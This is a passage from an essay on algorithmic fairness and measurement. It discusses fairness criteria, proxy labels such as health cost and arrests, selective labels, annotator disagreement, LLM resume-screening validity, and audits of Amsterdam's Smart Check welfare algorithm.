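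*Predictive parity*, the standard Northpointe relied on, requires the same share of flags to be correct in both groups. Yeom and Tschantz show that it allows almost any gap between the groups' flag rates, whichever assumption is true. If 80 of 1,000 people in group A and 160 of 1,000 in group B have a recorded offence, a model that uses little except group membership could flag 1% of group A and 99% of group B and still pass, as long as 16.1% of its flags were correct in each group.

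Yeom and Tschantz take this as an argument for preferring equalized odds. It shows that predictive parity isn't enough by itself, but a court could require it along with something else. Their own criterion isn't enough by itself either. If half of each group reoffends, a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other flags both groups equally often, so it doesn't amplify any disparity. They accept that passing their criterion doesn't rule out discrimination.

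Researchers disagree about which measures fit which philosophical assumptions. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, agrees that demographic parity suits people who think a disparity reflects injustice. But he also associates equal false positive rates with that view, and calibration with the view that the disparity is harmless. Yeom and Tschantz have the better argument about biased records, because error rates calculated from the records can't be used to detect errors in those records. Someone might still want equal error rates for another reason, such as sharing the burden of mistakes.

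### Two worlds with the same records

The two groups' counts of 80 and 160 recorded offenders could come from two very different situations. We assume for simplicity that police never record an innocent person.

In world one, 20% of each group offends, but police record 40% of offenders in group A and 80% in group B. In world two, 10% of group A and 20% of group B offend, and police record 80% of offenders in both groups. World one fits "we're all equal". World two is closer to "what you see is what you get", but not an exact fit, since a fifth of offenders have no record.

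Suppose a company builds a model that predicts the records perfectly. It flags the 80 people in group A and the 160 in group B, and nobody else.

| | World one, group A | World one, group B | World two, group A | World two, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual offenders | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded and flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Error rates measured against the records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
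| Share of actual offenders missed | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unflagged people who offended | 13.0% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |

An auditor with only the records would get the same results in both worlds. In both, the model has no false positives or false negatives, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity because it flags 8% of group A and 16% of group B.

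Measured against actual offending, the model is twice as likely to flag an offender in group B as an offender in group A in world one. In world two, it has an 80% chance of flagging an offender in either group. The last row of the table reverses between the two worlds. Among unflagged people, members of group A are nearly three times as likely to be offenders as members of group B in world one, but in world two members of group B are about twice as likely to be.

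More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the share of a group with a record is the share that offends multiplied by the share of offenders whom police record. For group A, this product is 8%, which could be 20% × 40%, 10% × 80% or 32% × 25%. In the last case, group A would offend more than group B despite having half as many records.

Yeom and Tschantz recognise that reality usually lies between the two assumptions. They define α as the true gap between the groups divided by the recorded gap, and propose a test that limits the gap in flags to α times the recorded gap. In world one, α is 0 and the test is the same as demographic parity. However, they allow only values of α from 0 to 1, and in world two α is 1.25, because the true gap is 10 points and the recorded gap is 8. Missing the same proportion of offenders in each group makes the recorded gap smaller than the true one. Using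 their test also requires a value for α, which nobody can calculate from the records.

### Evidence from outside the records

Telling the worlds apart requires an estimate of offending that doesn't depend on whom the police record. One option is a confidential survey that asks people what they have done, like the one Lum and Isaac used to estimate drug use in Oakland. If 200 randomly chosen people from each group answered honestly, about 40 in each group would report an offence in world one, compared with about 20 and 40 in world two. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 4 percentage points, so a survey of this size would usually distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap.

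But people may not answer honestly. If half of the offenders in group A denied offending and everyone else told the truth, a survey in world one would find rates of 10% and 20%, the same as an honest survey in world two. For crimes with victims, researchers could instead ask people whether anyone had robbed or assaulted them, and what the offender looked like. Victims have less reason to protect the offender, but they may misjudge the offender's group, and this method can't count drug use.

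For some offences, such as travelling without a ticket, inspectors can check people at random. They could check every passenger on randomly chosen trains. In world one they would find equal rates in the two groups, and in world two they would find a rate twice as high in group B as in group A. They could also look up how many of the people they caught already had a record. In world one, it would be about 40% in group A and 80% in group B, and in world two it would be 80% in both. This assumes that having a record doesn't change how people behave. If a first fine made people in one group start buying tickets, a smaller share of those caught in that group would have records.

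Each method depends on an assumption, but the methods would go wrong for different reasons. If a survey and a random check both found equal offending, someone who still believed in world two would have to explain why two unrelated errors had produced the same answer. Partial evidence can also help. Yeom and Tschantz cite reporting on marijuana arrests in New York as evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. This counts against treating arrest records as an accurate measure of offending, but it doesn't establish that the groups offend equally, and it may not apply to crimes that police have less discretion to ignore.

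### Accurate records of an unjust situation

Suppose the surveys and random checks all point to world two, where group B really does offend twice as often. Suppose also that the difference exists because the city spent decades keeping people in group B out of decent schools and jobs. The records are then a reasonably accurate guide to how the groups compare, and the situation they describe is unjust.

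Binns's example of a bank shows how easily people can confuse this with misrecording. The bank's records show women have repaid loans less often than men. Binns suggests this could be because clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, or because women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. He treats both as unjust disparities that a fair model should ignore, but they call for different remedies.

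Suppose the bank recorded 60 defaults per 1,000 men and 110 per 1,000 women. It checks the payment dates and finds that clerks had excused 30 men per 1,000 for delays that counted as defaults when women paid late. Correcting this raises the men's figure to 90. The remaining gap of 20 comes from women who really did fall behind because they were raising children alone. More precise payment dates would only confirm this gap. With better information about which single parents are likely to repay, the bank could avoid refusing all of them, but it would still refuse some women because of a burden that men didn't fairly share.

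The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that prediction itself carries past inequalities into the future, so cleaning up the data can't fully solve the problem. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, uses the term *compounding injustice* for treating the effects of an earlier injustice as a reason to disadvantage its victims again. On her view, a bank can do wrong by acting on a true belief about who will repay.

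This doesn't mean the bank has to lend to everyone at the same rate. A loan that the borrower can't repay may leave her worse off than a refusal. If a court ignores a real difference in risk, there will be more crimes, and the victims may well belong to group B too. Binns notes that people disagree about how much responsibility decision-makers have for correcting inequalities. A bank that didn't cause the problem may reasonably object to bearing the whole burden, but a single parent has at least as good a reason to object.

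Friedler and colleagues allow "we're all equal" to cover this case. They say it can mean either that the groups are alike, or that a decision-maker should treat them as if they were, because the differences come from things outside people's control. They use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same, but evidence can refute only the first reading. A good survey showing that group B offends twice as often would defeat the argument for demographic parity based on equal offending, but not the argument that people shouldn't suffer for the city's past policies. In world one, flagging the groups more equally could bring the model closer to actual offending, if the company could identify the missing offenders in group A. In world two, flagging them equally would mean more mistakes, which someone would have to justify.

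Bickel and his colleagues cleared Berkeley's admissions committees of discrimination, but they also concluded that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that retellings often omit this second conclusion, and that the outcome can still be unfair even if every committee was impartial. A better model of admissions decisions wouldn't correct any unfairness that arose before the women applied.

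Someone could object that an accurate record of injustice is just an inaccurate record of something else. Suppose a student whose school had no physics teacher does badly in a physics exam. The exam correctly measures how much physics she knows but underestimates how much she would have known with a teacher. Friedler and colleagues describe colleges that select for achievement at the time of admission, for potential at birth, or for what applicants would be like if their class backgrounds were equal. The same exam result could be accurate for the first kind of college and badly misleading for the other two.

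This is a fair point about the word "accurate", but measurement can't settle the moral question. A test taken after a year of good teaching would be a better guide to what the student can learn. Before the college spends a year finding out, it has to decide whether to select people for what they can learn or for what they already know.

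## What an automated system is trained to predict

A college that decides to select applicants for their ability to learn still has to give its software a recorded outcome to predict. Nobody records that ability directly, so a developer might use first-year grades instead. The ability to learn is then the construct, and the grade is the *target label*, the outcome the software learns to predict. Even if the software predicts grades well, it helps the college only to the extent that grades reflect the ability to learn.

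### From a construct to a label

Social scientists call the step from a construct to something recordable *operationalisation*. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on biased software start at this step, because developers tend to treat the label as if it were the construct. In their example, men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging many reports wouldn't remove the error.

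*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it, and *validity* is whether the result is right. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven kinds. Several of their examples involve "value-added" scores, which American school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test results.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct hasn't changed? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
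| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive should have a higher social status than a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, which also affect social status |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents |
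| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking something else? | A measure of social status shouldn't match gender perfectly |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody built into it? | Patients with equal scores for medical need should be equally ill |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | People of lower social status tend to have worse health |
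| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools that live by test scores start teaching to the test |

A tool can pass one of these tests without measuring what it is meant to measure. Two risk tools that both use arrests will probably rate the same people as dangerous, which looks like convergent validity even if arrests are a poor guide to crime.

Consequential validity is harder to accept as a kind of validity, since an accurate measurement can do harm if someone misuses it. The best reply is that using a measure can change what it measures. Once teachers teach to the test, a high score is weaker evidence of good teaching. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, adds that choosing a measure is often a policy decision that nobody recognises as one. If a company judges how good employees are by their past salaries, people underpaid in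 earlier jobs will count as worse employees, although nobody at the company decided this.

### A health programme that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to choose patients for a care programme. The programme gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. Outside researchers rarely see how such products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target label.

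The programme was meant for patients who would benefit most. Nobody records benefit, so health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The algorithm's designers used future medical spending as a proxy for need. They did not give the algorithm the patients' race.

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, comparing each patient's score, based on one year's insurance claims, with their costs and health the next year. The algorithm was fair when judged by the label it was trained to predict, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

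The two findings are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Every patient had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, software that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

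A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose each one. If Black patients get less care, doctors probably miss more of their illnesses, so the real gap would be larger than the count shows. The laboratory results also show a gap in the same direction.

To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new algorithms on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

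| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have missed this, because each algorithm did reasonably well at finding patients with the other two outcomes.

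The study's better-known estimate is that fixing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, so no real algorithm could fully match its result.

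The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the team and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use a better label in a future version. The experiment was successful, but it had not changed anyone's care when the team reported it in 2019. The team also warned that other companies might be less cooperative.

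Other organisations have kept using convenient labels. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a system meant to detect fraud in British welfare claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the system instead predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Investigations later found that its errors were unevenly distributed by age and disability.

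### Arrest as a proxy for offending

The label for COMPAS is a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Plenty of evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Some researchers therefore test risk tools only against arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether arrests for violent crimes are a better label. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, and police had recorded each person's race as Black or White.

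| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders. If the same is true of released defendants, records of violent arrests understate offending by Black defendants more than by White defendants. Records of drug arrests probably have the opposite bias, so an analyst who assumed that police always over-record Black offending could make a label for violent crime less accurate.

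Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate much more for Black offenders than for White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. If police neglect is the cause, the records that make some Black offenders look safer also reflect an injustice to Black victims.

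These figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and Florida was not one of the 16 states. They also describe single incidents, while COMPAS predicts whether a person will be arrested at all in two years. If each offence leads to an arrest with probability a, independently of the others, someone who commits n offences has a

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

chance of at least one arrest. At the rates for simple assault, the chance after one offence is 57% for a White offender and 43% for a Black one. After five offences it is 99% and 94%. Arrest is therefore a more even-handed label for people who offend often than for people who offend once.

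Arrest is a poor label for rape whatever the offender's race. If 27% of reported rapes lead to an arrest, someone who committed two reported rapes would have a 53% chance of avoiding arrest for both. Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk tools could severely underestimate how often sex offenders reoffend. An audit that used arrests as its ground truth would not detect this error, just as it could not distinguish between the two imagined worlds with identical police records.

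### People who have no outcome

Even a perfect record of crimes would leave out what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a hospital may not learn whether a lump is cancerous unless someone takes a biopsy. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. As Coston points out, the COMPAS data cover only people who had the opportunity to reoffend, although courts use such tools to assess everyone.

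Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. A judge sees them in court, releases 700 and detains 300 who seem threatening. Of the 700, 140 reoffend, so software trained on their records estimates a 20% risk for anyone with such a file. If half of the 300 would also have reoffended, the true figure for the whole group is 290 in 1,000, or 29%. A court that relied on the software and released everyone would expect 200 people to reoffend, but 290 would. Without an assumption about the 300, the records show only that the true figure is between 14% and 44%.

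Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups. If judges release people from group B only when they seem very safe, the released members of B will reoffend less than the released members of A, even if the groups are equally dangerous overall. Software trained on these outcomes would underestimate the risk for the rest of group B.

Differences between judges can help an analyst estimate how many detained defendants would have reoffended if released. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 similar cases to each of two judges. The stricter judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend, and the more lenient judge releases 900, of whom 230 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, the extra 200 people account for 90 of the reoffenders, a rate of 45%. The analyst can then apply that rate to 200 of the 300 people the stricter judge detained, but neither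 judge's records show what the other 100 would do if released. An employer could learn more by hiring a few applicants at random, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants that way.

### Labels that people supply

Some labels record a person's judgement rather than an event. A company that wants software to remove abusive posts, for example, might pay people called *annotators* to mark which posts are abusive. In 2023, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that people asked about the facts labelled the same items differently from people asked whether a rule had been broken. Suppose a block of flats bans aggressive dogs. Someone might agree that a barking dog looks aggressive but not think that it breaks the rule, perhaps because a stranger had startled it. If people often make such allowances, software trained on their answers about aggression will enforce the rule more harshly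 than they would.

Annotators who answer the same question also disagree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement that can go wrong in three ways. The item may be hard, the annotator may have a lasting tendency to make certain mistakes, or the annotator may be tired or distracted that day. They write an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as

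Y* = μ + β + ρ + σ,

where μ stands for the true label, β for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the annotator's habits and σ for passing lapses. For questions such as whether a joke is offensive, they also allow each annotator to have a different "true" answer.

They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them. They typically approved about 90% of them. Approval varied slightly more with who was judging (a variance of 1.16) than with the item (0.94). Particular pairs of people also tended to agree or disagree with each other (0.23).

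Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than one shared truth, but their figures are mixed. They say the clearest sign of individual truths would be much more variation between the writers of labels, and between pairs of people, than between items. Both were smaller than the variation between items, and the variance between writers was only 0.02. Two judges can also agree about the right answer while one demands a better explanation. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the method is useful because different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Clearer instructions may help with hard items, while a majority vote on a question of values hides the minority's view.

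Developers often use language models to label data or grade other models' answers because this is cheaper than paying people. Researchers usually defend the practice by showing that a model's ratings agree with human ones. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, object that agreement is good evidence only if the human ratings are valid. In a popular set of human ratings they examined, annotators rated the fluency of news summaries from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later researchers asked models to rate fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, sometimes without defining it. Models also confuse fluency with other qualities, such as relevance. A more capable model may follow a definition more closely, but agreement with unclear human ratings still won't show that its ratings are right.

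### Testing what a score predicts

Coston proposes a statistical test for discriminant validity, which checks whether a score predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. An analyst first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome. The analyst then penalises each prediction by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to what happened, and compares the penalties. Passing is evidence that the score predicts the right thing, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

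Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of students, but not for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A version trained to hide information about race didn't pass either.

The 91% is less damning than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. After recalibration, a score that contained no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The penalty for race would be −ln(0.93), or 0.07, for each white student, and the penalty for grades would be −ln(0.5), or 0.69, for every student. The score would therefore seem to predict race better than first-year grades for 93% of students.

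Another of Coston's figures is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. The model's score was higher for a randomly chosen white student than for a randomly chosen non-white one 89% of the time. It was higher for a student with above-median first-year grades than for one with lower grades only 63% of the time. So the model separated students by race better than by first-year grades. Part of the reason may be selective labels, since only people who got into law school have law school grades. Students with high scores may also attend more competitive schools, where good grades are harder to get.

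COMPAS did not pass for age or race, although the race result was very close: its p-value was 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025. For age, Coston wanted to know whether COMPAS does more than identify defendants under 25. Comparing how well it predicts youth and rearrest doesn't show this, because a score could predict both well. Checking whether the score predicts rearrest among defendants of the same age would be more direct.

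In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of CVs for which they knew the right answer. They collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write a CV that met each job's requirements exactly. They made better and worse versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications or removing one to three required ones. For other pairs, they kept the qualifications equal and changed only signs of race and sex, such as names or awards. A valid screener should choose the better candidate and decline to choose between equal ones.

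| Model | Chose the better CV (one qualification changed) | Chose the better CV (three changed) | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The ranges depend on which model wrote the CVs. Llama 3.3 appears to do worse than chance in the first column, but 94% of its errors were refusals to choose, and an employer could pass those cases to a person. Llama 3.1 more often made the worse mistake of picking the weaker candidate. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equal candidates, several picked white men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

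Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average with real CVs. Any such test is also limited in what it can show, because the "better" candidate is the one who meets more of the advertisement's criteria. If an employer asks for a degree that the job doesn't need, a model with a perfect score will reject good workers who don't have one.

### When a flawed proxy is better than human judgement

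Defenders of these systems can reply that people use flawed proxies too. A judge may rely on a defendant's manner, and an interviewer may rely on a handshake. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues have used bail decisions to argue that software can do better than unaided judges even if the label it is trained to predict is imperfect.

The health study provides some support for this. The programme enrolled 1.3% of patients, largely based on how doctors responded to the scores, and these patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the same number had been enrolled by predicted cost alone, they would have had 4.7% of the conditions. Predicted cost, though a flawed proxy, was therefore better at finding illness, but it was slightly worse for Black patients, who would have made up 17.2% of the group instead of 19.2%. The doctors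 had seen information from the algorithm and had to follow eligibility rules, so this comparison didn't test their unaided judgement.

The reply succeeds only if the comparison uses a measure closer to the construct than the proxy is. A judge who worries mainly about violence will probably predict arrests of any kind less accurately than software, but may still be better at predicting what the court cares about. The comparison also has to account for selective labels, because nobody knows how the people the judge detained would have behaved if released. And the results have to be checked for each group, since software can be more accurate than people on average while making more mistakes about one group than they did.

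If software passes those checks and no better label is available, refusing to use it because its label is imperfect would leave people worse off. But the hospital had a better label, because its records already contained diagnoses. Choosing patients by their number of chronic conditions would have selected a group that accounted for 7.6% of the illness and was 29.2% Black.

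## What a fairness audit can show under each view of data

An auditor who checked only whether the hospital's software predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients would have found almost nothing wrong with it. She would have found the fault only by questioning whether spending was the right thing to predict. How much an auditor questions her records depends on what she thinks data are, so each view of raw data leads to a different kind of audit.

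A strong empiricist treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. She audits a system by comparing its outputs with those outcomes for each group and testing whether the error rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain.

A moderate empiricist makes the same comparison but also checks the labels and instruments. She has two people label the same cases separately, compares the labels with an independent measure, and examines a random sample of the people the system did not flag. She also checks whether the people in the training data resemble those the system will assess.

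An auditor who accepts the interpretation thesis does all of this and also examines choices that the other two auditors take for granted. She asks who decided what problem the system should solve, which groups nobody thought to compare, and what would happen if nobody built the system. As with datasets, a system should not fail just because people made choices in building it.

### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped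 it would flag fewer people but find more faulty applications, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and the number of addresses on file, to predict whether the application was "investigation worthy". It did not use nationality, gender or age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published error rates for the model's first version. The counts below are calculated from the newsroom's percentages.

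| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

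### Comparing flags with recorded outcomes

A strong empiricist's audit would have found these gaps immediately, and the city's own tests, which worked in much the same way, did find bias. But the records don't determine which gap matters. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged, while among flagged applicants, Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict, and it also arose from a difference between groups in the records. Here, the records show more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants as worth investigating.

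The city chose the measure in the last row, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. But when this share is equal, people whose applications have no faults can still face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in another. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another have faulty applications, and the model wrongly flags 16% of each group. The risk for people with no faults is then 40% in the first group and 20% in the second.

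By Amsterdam's measure, the first Smart Check model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) had warned that bias often comes from a model's use of sensitive information, such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, so leaving such information out was not enough to prevent bias. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

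To correct the model, the city *reweighted* the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 cases gives 50 in each group. Swapping the two weights for the remaining applicants also gives 50 in each group, so the model learns from data in which nationality and the label are unrelated. Reweighting makes sense if prejudice created the original difference, or if the city thinks the difference shouldn't count. The weights are the same either way, so the city can reweight the data without finding out whether prejudice was the cause.

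On the old test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications, where it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and barely changed the chance of finding a faulty application. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

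An account on Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, is more favorable to the model. It reports that the city's final evaluation found better performance than the old method and fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, but "inconclusive" is a reasonable description of a bias result from so few people. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The gap would be 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance alone could produce it.

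Comparing flags with outcomes was enough to reveal the problem that ended the project, but it showed the reversal only after the model had begun to affect real applicants. A single test before launch can't show how a system will behave later. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, used five years of decisions to compare groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. Independent audits of public systems in use are still rare.

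### Checking the label

A moderate empiricist would have started by examining the label. Whether an application is "investigation worthy" depends partly on who reviews it, unlike whether it contains an error. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 "correct" flags in the table would reflect prejudice that the model had learned to reproduce.

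The city could have tested this by giving a few hundred applications to two investigators who worked separately and didn't know what the model had predicted. It could then have compared their labels with the results of full investigations. During the pilot, by contrast, employees checked applications that the model had already flagged. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, mentions training and work instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much. Hiding the flags from some staff would have shown whether the training worked.

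A moderate audit would also have found that the training data did not resemble the people the model would assess. More than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The table has the same problem, since it implies that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation.

Suppose that only 7% of each group had deserved to be flagged, and that the model had caught the same share of those people with the same false positive rates. It would have flagged 45% of non-Dutch applicants and 27% of Dutch ones. About nine in ten flags would have been wrong, and the false discovery rate would have been slightly higher for non-Dutch applicants (91% against 89%), reversing the order in the table. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the calculation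 shows why a cut-off that looked sensible on the training data could flag far too many people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the pilot's cut-off was too low, and that raising it would easily have fixed this part of the problem.

It wouldn't necessarily have fixed the reversed bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, the people judging the flags may have used different standards, or the reversal may have been partly due to chance. A moderate audit could have distinguished between the first two explanations by having the pilot's reviewers rejudge a sample of the earlier applications. The audit probably couldn't have predicted the reversal, but it would have given the city good reason not to rely on the earlier, reassuring result.

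### Asking whether the city should use it at all

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, had a different objection. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, it said the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the pilot.

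Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also thought the project was a mistake. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system could use much of the same data, with similar errors, but someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of an investigation. Comparing Smart Check's error rates would not have revealed this alternative, because those rates describe only the system the city had decided to build.

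The choice of groups mattered too. Lighthouse Reports checked whether the model treated parents differently, which the city had not done, and found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap. Any of the three auditors could have calculated this, but only someone who asks which groups are missing has a systematic reason to look. Software can help find such groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that looks for signs of bias without demographic data, and applies it to a risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency had used to check on students. But a person still has to work out who is in an unusual group and whether the difference is unfair.

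Auditors should ask the same questions about the process that would be used instead of the model. When Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to them was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that officials can apply a faulty model to every applicant, while caseworkers' mistakes may partly cancel out. But here the caseworkers' mistakes also formed a pattern, which nobody had systematically tried to correct. The Council's members had always said that the old process was discriminatory, so they could consistently oppose both it and the model.

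How much a city should investigate its poorest residents is a political question, and an auditor has no special authority to decide it. But besides her measurements, she can report that the city council learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and that the committee representing the people affected had asked for it to stop. Elected politicians can then decide what to do.

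### What the journalists could not check

The journalists had much better access than most outside auditors. The city gave them several versions of the model, along with its code and documentation. But European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and sent back totals.

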